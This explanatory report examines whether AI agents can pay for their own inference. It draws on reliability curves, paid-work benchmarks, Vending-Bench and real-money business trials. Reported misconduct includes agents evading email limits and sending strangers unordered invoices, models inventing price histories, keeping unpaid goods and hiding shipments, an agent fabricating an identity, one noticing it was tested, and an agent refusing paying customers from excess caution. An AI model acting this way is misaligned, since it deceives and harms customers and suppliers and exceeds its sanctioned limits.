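
When a failure costs as much as the job pays, all three curves give a reach of just under one horizon, because each passes through 50% at exactly one horizon. Free tokens would extend that reach by less than a tenth. All three curves also depend on the assumption that longer jobs fail more often, which may not hold for every kind of freelance work.

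### Does an agent get safer as it works?

A k below 1 can arise even if agents don't become more reliable as they get into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot show that they do. Suppose every task has its own constant failure rate, but some tasks are much easier than others. Successes on long tasks then come mainly from the easy ones, so the overall curve flattens even though the failure rate never falls within a run.

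Under certain assumptions, repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within a task, an agent is as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as on one run of a two-hour task. Two one-hour successes should be less likely than one two-hour success if the rate falls as the agent works, and more likely if it rises.

Zhao applied this test to METR's public records and found no sign of falling rates in any model. For the five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed towards rising rates. The newer release gave mixed results, and the effect disappeared for all ten of its frontier models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed humans doing. Even a clear rise could mean either that errors build up during a run or that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest.

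*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also gives some support to a constant failure rate per step. It compared how well different curves fit 10,664 runs by nine models. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a geometric decline, in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. The other eight had a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a certain task length and then failing. If that length were known, an agent could take jobs just short of it at very little risk.

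Zhao's result affects how the agent should work, but not the reach figures in the table, which depend only on how many jobs of each length an agent completes. An agent halfway through a long job has no good reason to think the second half will be safer. If the flattening comes from differences between tasks, learning to recognise the easy long jobs before bidding may be worth more than retrying the hard ones.

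### Two forecasts for self-funding agents

In February 2026, a forum writer used these curves to estimate when agents could support themselves. The first version used the half-life model with a five-hour horizon. It assumed 80 steps per work-hour at 22 cents each, or $17.60 per work-hour, compared with $150 for a human. The agent's cost per success exceeded the human's price for tasks longer than roughly 12 to 16 hours. The second version used a Weibull curve with k = 0.7, which raised that threshold to about 24 hours.

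The second version also included the cost of checking the work. If a human reviewer spends a fifth of the task's length on each attempt, review costs $30 per work-hour, considerably more than inference. Adding that to c cuts the agent's reach from about 25 hours to about ten. For a 40-hour job, even an agent with free inference would need a 12-hour horizon for review to cost less than hiring a human to do the job.

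An agent without a sponsor might use a second AI to review its work. If this reviewer is assumed to catch 45% of failures, 64% of what the pair delivers is good with a 40-hour horizon and 40-hour jobs. At $6,000 per job, the pair makes between $2 million and $3 million a year. To earn this, it must sell about 60 jobs every month, and the forecast includes no advertising cost.

The checker is also assumed rather than measured. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined nine closed-loop research systems, and the only one with an externally validated check predated language-model agents. Even a weak checker would help, though. If failures cost as much as the job pays and the agent can withhold bad work without penalty, catching 45% of failures raises its reach under the half-life model from 0.96 to 1.4 horizons, before counting the cost of the checker.

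The writer thinks the main obstacle is getting started. The forecast treats finding clients, setting up payments and building a web presence as a single task of 160 work-hours. It starts from a five-hour horizon in February 2026 and doubles it every seven months. The last column below instead starts from METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month and doubles it every 129 days.

| 50% horizon | Chance that one start-up attempt succeeds | Forecast date | Date on the faster trend |
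|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.8% | September 2026 | Passed by February 2026 |
| 20 hours | 5% | April 2027 | May 2026 |
| 40 hours | 16% | November 2027 | October 2026 |
| 80 hours | 32% | June 2028 | February 2027 |
| 160 hours | 50% | January 2029 | June 2027 |

At a 40-hour horizon, the writer calculates an 83% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and so expects self-funding pairs to become plausible from late 2027. This calculation again assumes that the attempts are independent. If an agent that fails once usually fails again for the same reason, its chance of succeeding in ten attempts could be not far above the 16% for a single attempt.

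### Testing the dates against measured horizons

The forecast was out of date almost immediately. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

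The October 2026 date for a 40-hour horizon is therefore an extrapolation from an uncertain starting point. Starting from the bottom of Cotra's interval would move it to March 2027, still eight months ahead of the forecast. Other errors probably matter less to the dates:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis handles human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift of that size would move each date by about five months.
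- In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noisy human times might lower frontier horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 30% cut would delay the dates by about two months.
- Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate, so horizons that count them are too long.

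A more serious problem is that these horizons come mainly from automatically scored software tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and finds that agents do substantially worse when humans judge their work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

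METR's November update addresses part of this gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

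Starting a business is probably more like those open-ended tasks than like fixing software. On the faster trend, the best software horizon would be about 56 hours by early December 2026. Dividing that by Naam's factor of 33 leaves 1.7 hours, and at that horizon the forecast's formula gives almost no chance of completing a 160-hour start-up plan. The conversion is rough because Naam's ratio applies to 80% horizons and research work. But the result would fit the Andon Labs trial, in which every business lost money even though the organisers had already done much of the setup.

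So the forecast's dates look too late for software ability and may well be too early for starting a business. An agent could avoid some of the difficulty of starting one if a sponsor gave it a working shop or freelance account. Its horizon on individual jobs would then matter more than its horizon on the start-up plan.

### How small a model could pay its way

When failures are costly, an agent needs a horizon slightly longer than its jobs, whatever its tokens cost. The cheapest viable model for a kind of work is therefore the cheapest one with a long enough horizon on that work.

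There is little evidence on which small or open-weight models could earn more than they cost to run. METR has measured several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, but it last added one to its public chart in November 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which models cannot be good general-purpose agents, however well developers train them to imitate larger ones. It does not say how many parameters that would be, and its view is a judgement rather than a measurement.

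A small model with a three-minute horizon may be closer to doing half-hour jobs than that horizon suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

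The value of a cheaper model also depends on how far it lags behind the best. Suppose an open-weight model is six months behind a frontier model with a 12-hour horizon. At the 129-day doubling time, its horizon is about 4.5 hours. Suppose it also costs an eighth as much, at 45 cents per work-hour instead of $3.60, which is roughly the ratio between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 for the example hour. Under the half-life model, the cheaper model would complete 86% of one-hour jobs and the frontier model 94%.

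If failures cost nothing, the frontier model earns more than the open-weight model on any one-hour job that pays over about $36, because its extra successes are worth more than its extra token costs. If a failure costs as much as the job pays, that threshold falls to about $18. Below the threshold, the open-weight model is the better choice. Even if failures cost nothing, the frontier model loses money on one-hour jobs that pay less than $3.80, while the open-weight model breaks even at about 53 cents.

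## Benchmarks of paid work and simulated businesses

METR's tasks have no price, so the break-even calculations so far are based on assumptions about what a client would pay. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from real jobs. It collects 240 finished projects, most from freelancers on Upwork, including ring designs, animated advertisements, floor plans and browser games. Each project comes with a brief, any input files and the work the freelancer delivered, and 95% also have a price.

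The prices add up to $143,991. The mean project cost $632.60 and took 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour, far less than the $120 to $150 an hour that the earlier comparisons used for software engineers. The median project cost $200. A few expensive projects raise the mean, and the largest, at $22,500, accounts for about 16% of the total.

An agent reads the brief and the files and submits its work once. Three people compare this work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. This is a demanding standard, since a client might accept slightly worse work from a cheaper supplier. But the evaluators spent only about 11 minutes on each comparison, and a client who used the delivered files might find more faults.

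### From 2.5% to 41.3%

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%). Many failures were basic. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of the required eight-minute one, and nearly 18% of all deliveries had corrupted files.

Import AI (2026) reported the next big jump in July 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%. Fable 5's score covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The current figure, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects.

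Some of this rise came from a better set-up. In the first tests, agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a graphics chip when a project needed one, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. More time and software alone probably explain little of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers had improved both. For a self-funding agent, a gain from the set-up is worth as much as one from the model, as long as the agent can afford both.

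Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* still ranks Fable 5 first and does not list Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's 41.3% for Fable 5.2 is therefore the latest score for a frontier model. Epoch AI has tried both newer models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

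### What an attempt is worth

The Center for AI Safety capped spending per project at $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and at $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The table below compares these caps with the expected income per attempt, using the mean price rounded down to $600.

| Model | Success rate | Income per attempt at $600 | Income per attempt at $200 | Spending cap | Price needed to cover the cap |
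|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $37.50 | $12.50 | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $17 | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $32 | $150 | $949 |

An agent that spent the full cap on every attempt would break even with Opus 4.8 and lose $55 per attempt with Fable 5, although Fable 5 succeeds almost twice as often. At the median price of $200, all three models would lose money. Fable 5.2 succeeds 41.3% of the time, so at the mean project price it would earn an average of $248 per attempt, leaving $98 even if it spent $150 each time. With the same spending, it would lose an average of $67 per attempt on a $200 project, so an agent should set its budget according to what the job pays.

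These caps are a much larger share of human pay than the 3% in the study of METR's successful runs. Spread over 28.9 hours of human work, $150 is about $5.20 per hour, or nearly a quarter of what the freelancer earned. Freelance clients pay much less per hour than employers of software engineers, and the index includes failed attempts, which are the majority.

Actual spending was lower than the caps, possibly by a lot. The Center for AI Safety chose caps that most runs would not reach. In the 2025 tests, agents could spend up to $30 per project but used an average of $2.34. The July agents probably used a larger share of their budgets, because they kept revising until the critic approved. Fable 5 would break even if it spent an average of $95 per project. A self-funding agent might also need to rent the graphics chip that the testers provided. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, a full 24-hour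 run would add $72.

### Dollars earned

Multiplying the success rate by the mean price overstates an agent's earnings if it succeeds less often on expensive projects, as agents did in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues added up the prices of the projects each agent completed, and the total for Manus's six projects was $1,720. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the money on offer. Its average success was therefore worth $287, compared with a mean price of $633 across all projects. If Fable 5's successes were equally cheap, an attempt would be worth $45 rather than $95. But six projects are too few to establish a pattern, and the July update gives no dollar totals.

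Even so, Manus may have earned more than its inference cost. Its $1,720 comes to $7.17 per attempt, about three times the average cost of $2.34, though that average covers all the agents and Manus's own cost could have been different. On these figures, an agent that fails 39 times out of 40 could still make a profit if failing cost it nothing beyond the attempt. But a loss of $5 on each failed project, from refunds or lost business, would eliminate that profit. Fable 5 could absorb a loss of about $24 per failure if it spent $75 per attempt, and Fable 5.2 could absorb about $167 if it spent $150.

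The index also has a measure called autoflation, which compares AI costs with human prices:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human price, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human price

For each project, the sum includes either the freelancer's price or the cost of the cheapest AI that succeeded, whichever is lower. If every AI failed, it includes the freelancer's price. This shows how far AI could lower the price of a fixed set of projects, but it leaves out the money that agents spent on failures. At $50 per attempt, Opus 4.8's 20 successes would cost $1,000 and bring in $12,000 at the mean price. Its 220 failures would cost another $11,000, so an agent that paid for all its attempts would only break even.

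### Longer projects were not harder

The reliability models in the previous section, including the half-life model, assume that agents fail more often on longer tasks. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the freelancer had taken and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. It still considers the assumption accurate for some kinds of work, such as coding. Across the whole index, the kind of work matters more than its length. Current agents can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

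Longer projects in the index tend to pay more, with a correlation of 0.785 between price and human working time on logarithmic scales. Models that do as well on long projects as on short ones should therefore succeed on expensive projects about as often as on cheap ones, and their average success is probably worth more than Manus's average of $287.

An agent could also improve its odds by specialising. Suppose a model succeeds on half of the projects in a few kinds of work that make up a quarter of the index, and on 4.4% of the rest. It would score 15.8% overall, the same as Fable 5. But if it bid only on the kinds of work it was good at, an attempt at a $600 project would be worth an average of $300, twice Fable 5's cap. The agent would need to know its strengths in advance, and finding them by trial and error would cost money. In 2025, most successes were in audio editing, image generation,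 report writing, web scraping and interactive charts.

The best work for an agent may be missing from the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, consists mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. According to Brand and Burnham, the top model in February 2026 matched or beat human professionals on 74% of GDPval's tasks, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. An agent that stuck to research and writing would fail much less often, but it would compete with every other agent that could do the same work.

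### An agent that checks its own work

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to build an automated judge. The judge, a frontier agent, opened both the AI's work and the freelancer's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its pass mark until it gave four older models about the same combined score as human evaluators had given them, 3.3%. They then used the judge on two newer models.

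| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

One of GPT-5.5's deliveries shows how a judge can miss a defect. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect its geometry, and current agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

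A self-funding agent without human help would need a similar judge to decide what to send to clients. Suppose it attempts 100 projects with Opus 4.8 and delivers only the 19 or so that the judge passes. Even if the judge never rejects good work, only about eight of those deliveries would be acceptable. Clients would probably refuse to pay for the other 11.

The judge would still be well worth using. In this best case it catches about 88% of Opus 4.8's failures, nearly twice the 45% assumed in the forecast for self-funding pairs. Bad deliveries outnumber good ones only because Opus 4.8 fails so often. If each bad delivery costs the agent $60, delivering everything would cost it $5,500 per 100 projects, and using the judge would cut that to about $630. These figures assume that dropping an accepted job costs the agent nothing, though a client might penalize that too.

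A working agent's judge would probably do worse, because it would have no professional version to compare with. The July agents already used this kind of check, with critics reviewing each draft against the brief, yet human evaluators rejected more than 80% of what even Fable 5 delivered. If an agent moves to a better model to lower its costs, a pass mark tuned on the old model's mistakes may also become too lenient, and the agent would learn this from unhappy clients.

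The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress. An agent needs a reliable judgment of a single job, which is harder to produce than a ranking.

### Work without clients

Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, a test of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. In all three, an AI gets one fixed prompt, works alone and hands in one set of results. People doing such work usually go back and forth with a client to find out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that workers delegate more tasks to AI, not that AI takes over whole jobs.

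The Remote Labor Index removes most of this back-and-forth. Its reviewers made sure every brief was complete, and the prompt told agents not to ask questions. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires talking to clients, joining a team or using a client's live systems, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimisation. The final projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

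Judging agents on a single delivery can also make them look worse than they would in practice. The index counts a faulty draft as a failure, but a real client might return it with a list of faults, and an agent that could fix them would still get paid.

The index also leaves out the cost of winning jobs, and its "dollars earned" figure counts every acceptable delivery as paid in full. The cost of winning work depends heavily on reputation. At the earlier guess of $4 to find a job, Fable 5 would spend about $25 on finding work for each successful project. If a record of failed projects made it win jobs a tenth as often, that would rise to about $253, more than the value of a median project.

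Irregular income would be a problem even with clients who pay promptly. An agent with a 15.8% success rate has an 18% chance of failing ten projects in a row, assuming the results are independent. At $75 per attempt, those failures would cost it $750 and bring in nothing. At Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate, that chance is about 0.5%. A more reliable model therefore earns more per attempt and needs a much smaller cash reserve.

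### A simulated year in the vending business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests some of the commercial skills that the freelance benchmarks leave out. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

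By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, followed by Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. When these three newer models ran machines at the same location, even the winner, GPT-6 Sol, made less than it had alone. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, four times the best AI result, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

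新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported in November that Fable 5.2 came only 12th. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and haggled weakly. It also realised it was being tested and recalled details of the benchmark's published design. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. Its low rank may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a business it believed was real.

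### Whether the vending agents pay for their tokens

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the simulation's instructions set the price of inference at $100 per million output tokens. This is 2.5 times the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's output and 200 times the price of GPT-6 Luna's. The flat price rewards models that write less but gives no advantage to models that are cheap to run. Andon Labs shows each model's real inference cost in a separate chart.

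By a rough estimate, the leading model's simulated profit would cover the real cost of running it. Andon Labs says that a run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, which would cost $2,400 to $4,000 at the $40 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra. A run has up to 6,000 messages, and the agent can keep at most 69,000 tokens of the record in view, so it might read about 414 million tokens. These would cost roughly $3,300 at full price or $170 if cached. Even the highest total, about $7,300, is less than half of GPT-6 Astra's $15,015 profit. If the simulation already deducts its own token charge from the balance, the real margin is larger.

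That profit averages about $41 a day over the year, twice the illustrative agent's $20 budget. But some models made part of their money in ways that would be risky in a real business. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when negotiating with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Real suppliers might stop delivering or sue the agent's owner.

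The simulated machine also has customers from the start. Its sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week, and the agent never has to advertise. In Andon Labs' trial with real businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model that leads the simulation, paid for advertising and still lost money.

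## Trials in which agents were told to make real money

To test whether agents can find customers of their own, several companies have given them real money and let them sell to real people.

### One app for 24 hours

In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took over GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had a computer, an email address, unlimited tokens, $250 in a bank account, $100 on a virtual card, and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the trial had lost $447.

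The agent's balance fell by $99.50, so the other $347.50 of the loss must have been inference, or about $14.50 per agent-hour. The agent read 320.7 million tokens at an average cost of $1.08 per million. OpenAI's flagship model cost $5 per million that summer, so the agent probably read most of the tokens from cache. Without the cache discount, its inference bill could have been more than four times as high.

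The agent found ways to improve the app but decided that finding users mattered more. It failed to post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta. Its one success was on a patient support forum, whose founder allowed it to post and then posted the message himself when a bot check blocked the agent. Later the agent paid $99.50 for 50 people to test the app and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy it, in effect paying people to become customers.

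In the last 12 hours the agent also changed the app's price six times, from a discounted $4.99 a year down to zero. Better pricing would not have helped much. If all 61 original users had bought the $4.99 plan, they would have paid $304, less than the inference bill even before Apple's commission.

Some of the trouble came from the set-up. The bank's card-issuing system was broken, and Bottleneck Labs had not tested it properly. The computer also ran out of memory and froze for three hours, an eighth of the trial, because the agent never noticed how much of it the browser was using.

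### Seven agents and eleven visitors

In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, the 72-hour one described earlier, seven agents used about $2,800 of inference and earned nothing. They had no existing business to take over, and they spent $360 of their combined $2,100 in starting money.

Seven agents running for 72 hours make 504 agent-hours, so inference cost about $5.56 per agent-hour. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the company stopped two of the agents early. At that rate, inference alone costs $933 a week per agent, compared with $140 for everything in the illustrative budget. Most of the difference comes from reading. These agents wrote about 14,000 tokens per agent-hour, close to the 15,000 in Anthropic's example session, but they read about 544,000, nearly eleven times as many as were read in that session.

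The average would have been higher if the agents had stayed awake. One slept for more than 40 hours. If it used an average share of the inference, $400, it cost at least $12.50 for each hour it was awake, close to the $14.50 in the first trial. An agent that worked around the clock at $12.50 an hour would need $2,100 a week to pay for its inference.

Some agents sent large numbers of messages to strangers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit code published on GitHub. When it reached its email limit, it bought a subscription to another email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. It then turned to Stripe because it emails every invoice to the customer, and sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for audits they had not ordered. xAI's Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News and offered to rewrite their CVs. It also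 reached an email limit and sent $81 of invoices to get around it. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all $12,431 of invoices.

Between them, the seven agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Even if every visitor came from an email, that is one visitor for every 254 emails.

So few people visited that the lack of sales is only weak evidence that the products were bad. Faisal says human-run businesses typically turn 4% of advertising clicks into purchases. At that rate, 11 visitors would produce less than half a sale. One developer did publicly call the Qwen agent's code audit useful, but had received it free in return for agreeing to post about it.

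### What a customer costs

Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages in its trial of 15 businesses, and all 12 sales came through Google Ads. This makes it possible to estimate what the agents paid for each customer.

Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales. Its five businesses took in $698, and the losses Andon Labs lists for them add up to $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,711. That is $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Only 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase. If the rate had been the typical 4%, and the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640 and the five businesses together would have lost about $70.

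One of the five might have made money if more of its clicks had led to sales. It sold reports that builders need for energy-code permits, and it lost $134 after making four sales worth $316. Assuming 1.7% of its clicks led to sales, a rate of 4% would have produced a profit of about $290. A business selling same-day funeral programmes charged more and made two sales worth $338, but it had spent so much that it would still have lost about $45 at that rate.

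These figures leave out the cost of inference because Andon Labs did not publish it. At Bottleneck Labs' average of $5.56 per agent-hour, 77 hours would cost $428 per business, which would roughly triple Fable's average loss of $203.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss because it spent little, but it sold nothing. It turned away paying customers because it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought Astra's conclusion that doing nothing was most profitable came more from pessimism than from data. Such caution makes an agent's money last longer, but the agent still has no income to cover later bills.

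### How the token budget changes what an agent tries

In the trials so far, the organisers paid for inference, so the agents could use any number of tokens without running out of money. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes an experiment in which Paras Chopra tested agents with limited tokens. The experiment involved no real money. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated the internet, a mailbox and a bitcoin wallet.

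Chopra told one agent that it had 10,000 tokens left and another that it had a million. Each would receive a million more for every $100 it deposited, and would "die" if it ran out. At that exchange rate, the small budget was worth $1 and the large one $100.

The agent with 10,000 tokens kept checking what it could do with the tokens it had left. It combined actions to save tokens and rejected any plan that looked too long. It also turned down dishonest ways to earn money, and gave up with 418 tokens left.

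The agent with a million tokens searched more widely before choosing what to try. It opened an account on a site that pays tips in bitcoin and submitted five answers. These could have earned it $10, enough to buy 100,000 tokens, but the site approved none of them. It also invented a name, birth date, address and work experience for job applications. It was still waiting for replies when it reached Chopra's limit of 50 turns, and neither agent earned anything.

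The experiment suggests that an agent with a very small reserve may not be able to afford a proper search for work. But Chopra compared only one main run at each budget, and both agents suspected early on that their world was simulated. The difference in honesty could easily be due to chance, or the richer agent may have assumed its lies would affect nobody.

### A shop with customers in the building

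In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, which put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic's employees were ready customers, and they could message the agent to request products or ask for a better price.

The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, mainly through bad pricing. According to Anthropic, the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to people who asked, and gave some items away. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off even though they were almost all of its customers. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

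Later in the year, loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes several changes that could explain this:

- The agent moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.
- It could always see what it had paid for an item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering.
- Its instructions made it check costs and delivery times before giving a quote. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes.
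- A second agent designed and sold custom merchandise, much of it at a decent profit.

Anthropic also added an agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite this agent. Since the models, tools and instructions all changed at the same time, it is unclear from the results how much each one contributed.

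The profits in Anthropic's offices also depended partly on employees gradually growing tired of trying to trick the agent into giving them bargains. When Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test a machine, the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The trials also depended on human work. People delivered goods, filled the shelves, checked purchases before the agent could make them, and saved it from bad decisions. Once, the agent and its chief executive were ready to agree a price for onions months in advance, until an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that staff could still monitor almost every customer conversation by hand, while other agents watched for misbehaviour.

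Anthropic does not list inference among the shop's costs, and including it could change the result. In one message, the chief executive agent reported a day's revenue of $408.75, or 208% of its target, so the target was about $197. At a 50% margin, the lowest that agent allowed, meeting the target would leave about $98 a day after paying for the goods. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial used about $133 of inference per day. The shop's models may have cost less to run, but a business can make a profit on the goods it sells and still not cover its inference costs.

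### From the office to the high street

By 2026, Andon Labs considered vending machines too easy for its agents. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that Andon Labs based this view on simulations and saw no need to repeat the real-world tests. Instead, the company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, decide what to do with the shop.

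Luna opened Andon Market, which sells games, books, gifts and a few snacks. By September, about five months after Business Insider first reported on the project, its original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of its tokens, according to press reports collected by Slashdot. It had lost roughly $8,000 a month, although part of that presumably went on fittings and opening stock. One reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers. Another interviewed a clerk an hour into his shift, when two people had come in and neither had bought anything.

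The shop also relies on people to run it. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs directly employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. Luna orders goods and tracks deliveries, while the workers do all the physical work. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself and an AI had a checklist. A self-funding agent could not guarantee its workers' pay in this way unless it already had a large reserve.

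### Ledgers that agents publish

Some online accounts of agents trying to make money are written in the agent's own name. These are weak evidence because nobody audits them, and a human owner may have written or edited them. Many also include requests for money, so readers may be paying for the story of an agent struggling to survive.

One of the more detailed accounts is samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. The agent earned the $50 from a single job in the second week, building a bot for an early client. It tried three publishing platforms and two marketplaces for agents, but account bans, posting limits and a lack of work closed off all five within 40 days. Over the remaining 39 days, it spent $30 a day, or $1,170, almost half its total spending, while it wrote essays and built a website for other agents. The post also offers a collection of essays for $5.

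Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a more ambitious plan, in which a human set up the accounts and gave an agent $100 on a prepaid card and a target of $10,000 in revenue within 60 days. The agent sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, so it needs 257 sales. If 4% of visitors bought the guide, it would need about 6,400 visitors, or 107 a day. Its log for the second day shows 24 visitors and no sales. Two days are far too few to judge the business, but the agent had already found a competitor that sold similar guides and still had no revenue after about 200 days.

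Some accounts come from agents built on Conway's Automaton, the template mentioned earlier. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis presents a first-person account by Fortune Cat, an agent on Conway Cloud. After more than 230 hours, it had $7.61 left. At a dollar an hour, the rate given earlier for its model, MiniMax M2.5, that would pay for less than eight hours of continuous running. The post lists several business models that supposedly work but gives no income figures, and it ends with a request for tips.

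Fortune Cat had also started 371 other agents, all of which had stopped. These were temporary workers that depended on Fortune Cat for money, so they don't show how often self-funding agents fail. Reports like this one also miss many failures, because an Automaton can publish an account only while it still has credit, from whatever source.

### Reported successes

Felix, with $177,417 of reported lifetime revenue, is still one of the strongest examples of an agent making money. Headlines about other successes understate how much of the work humans did.

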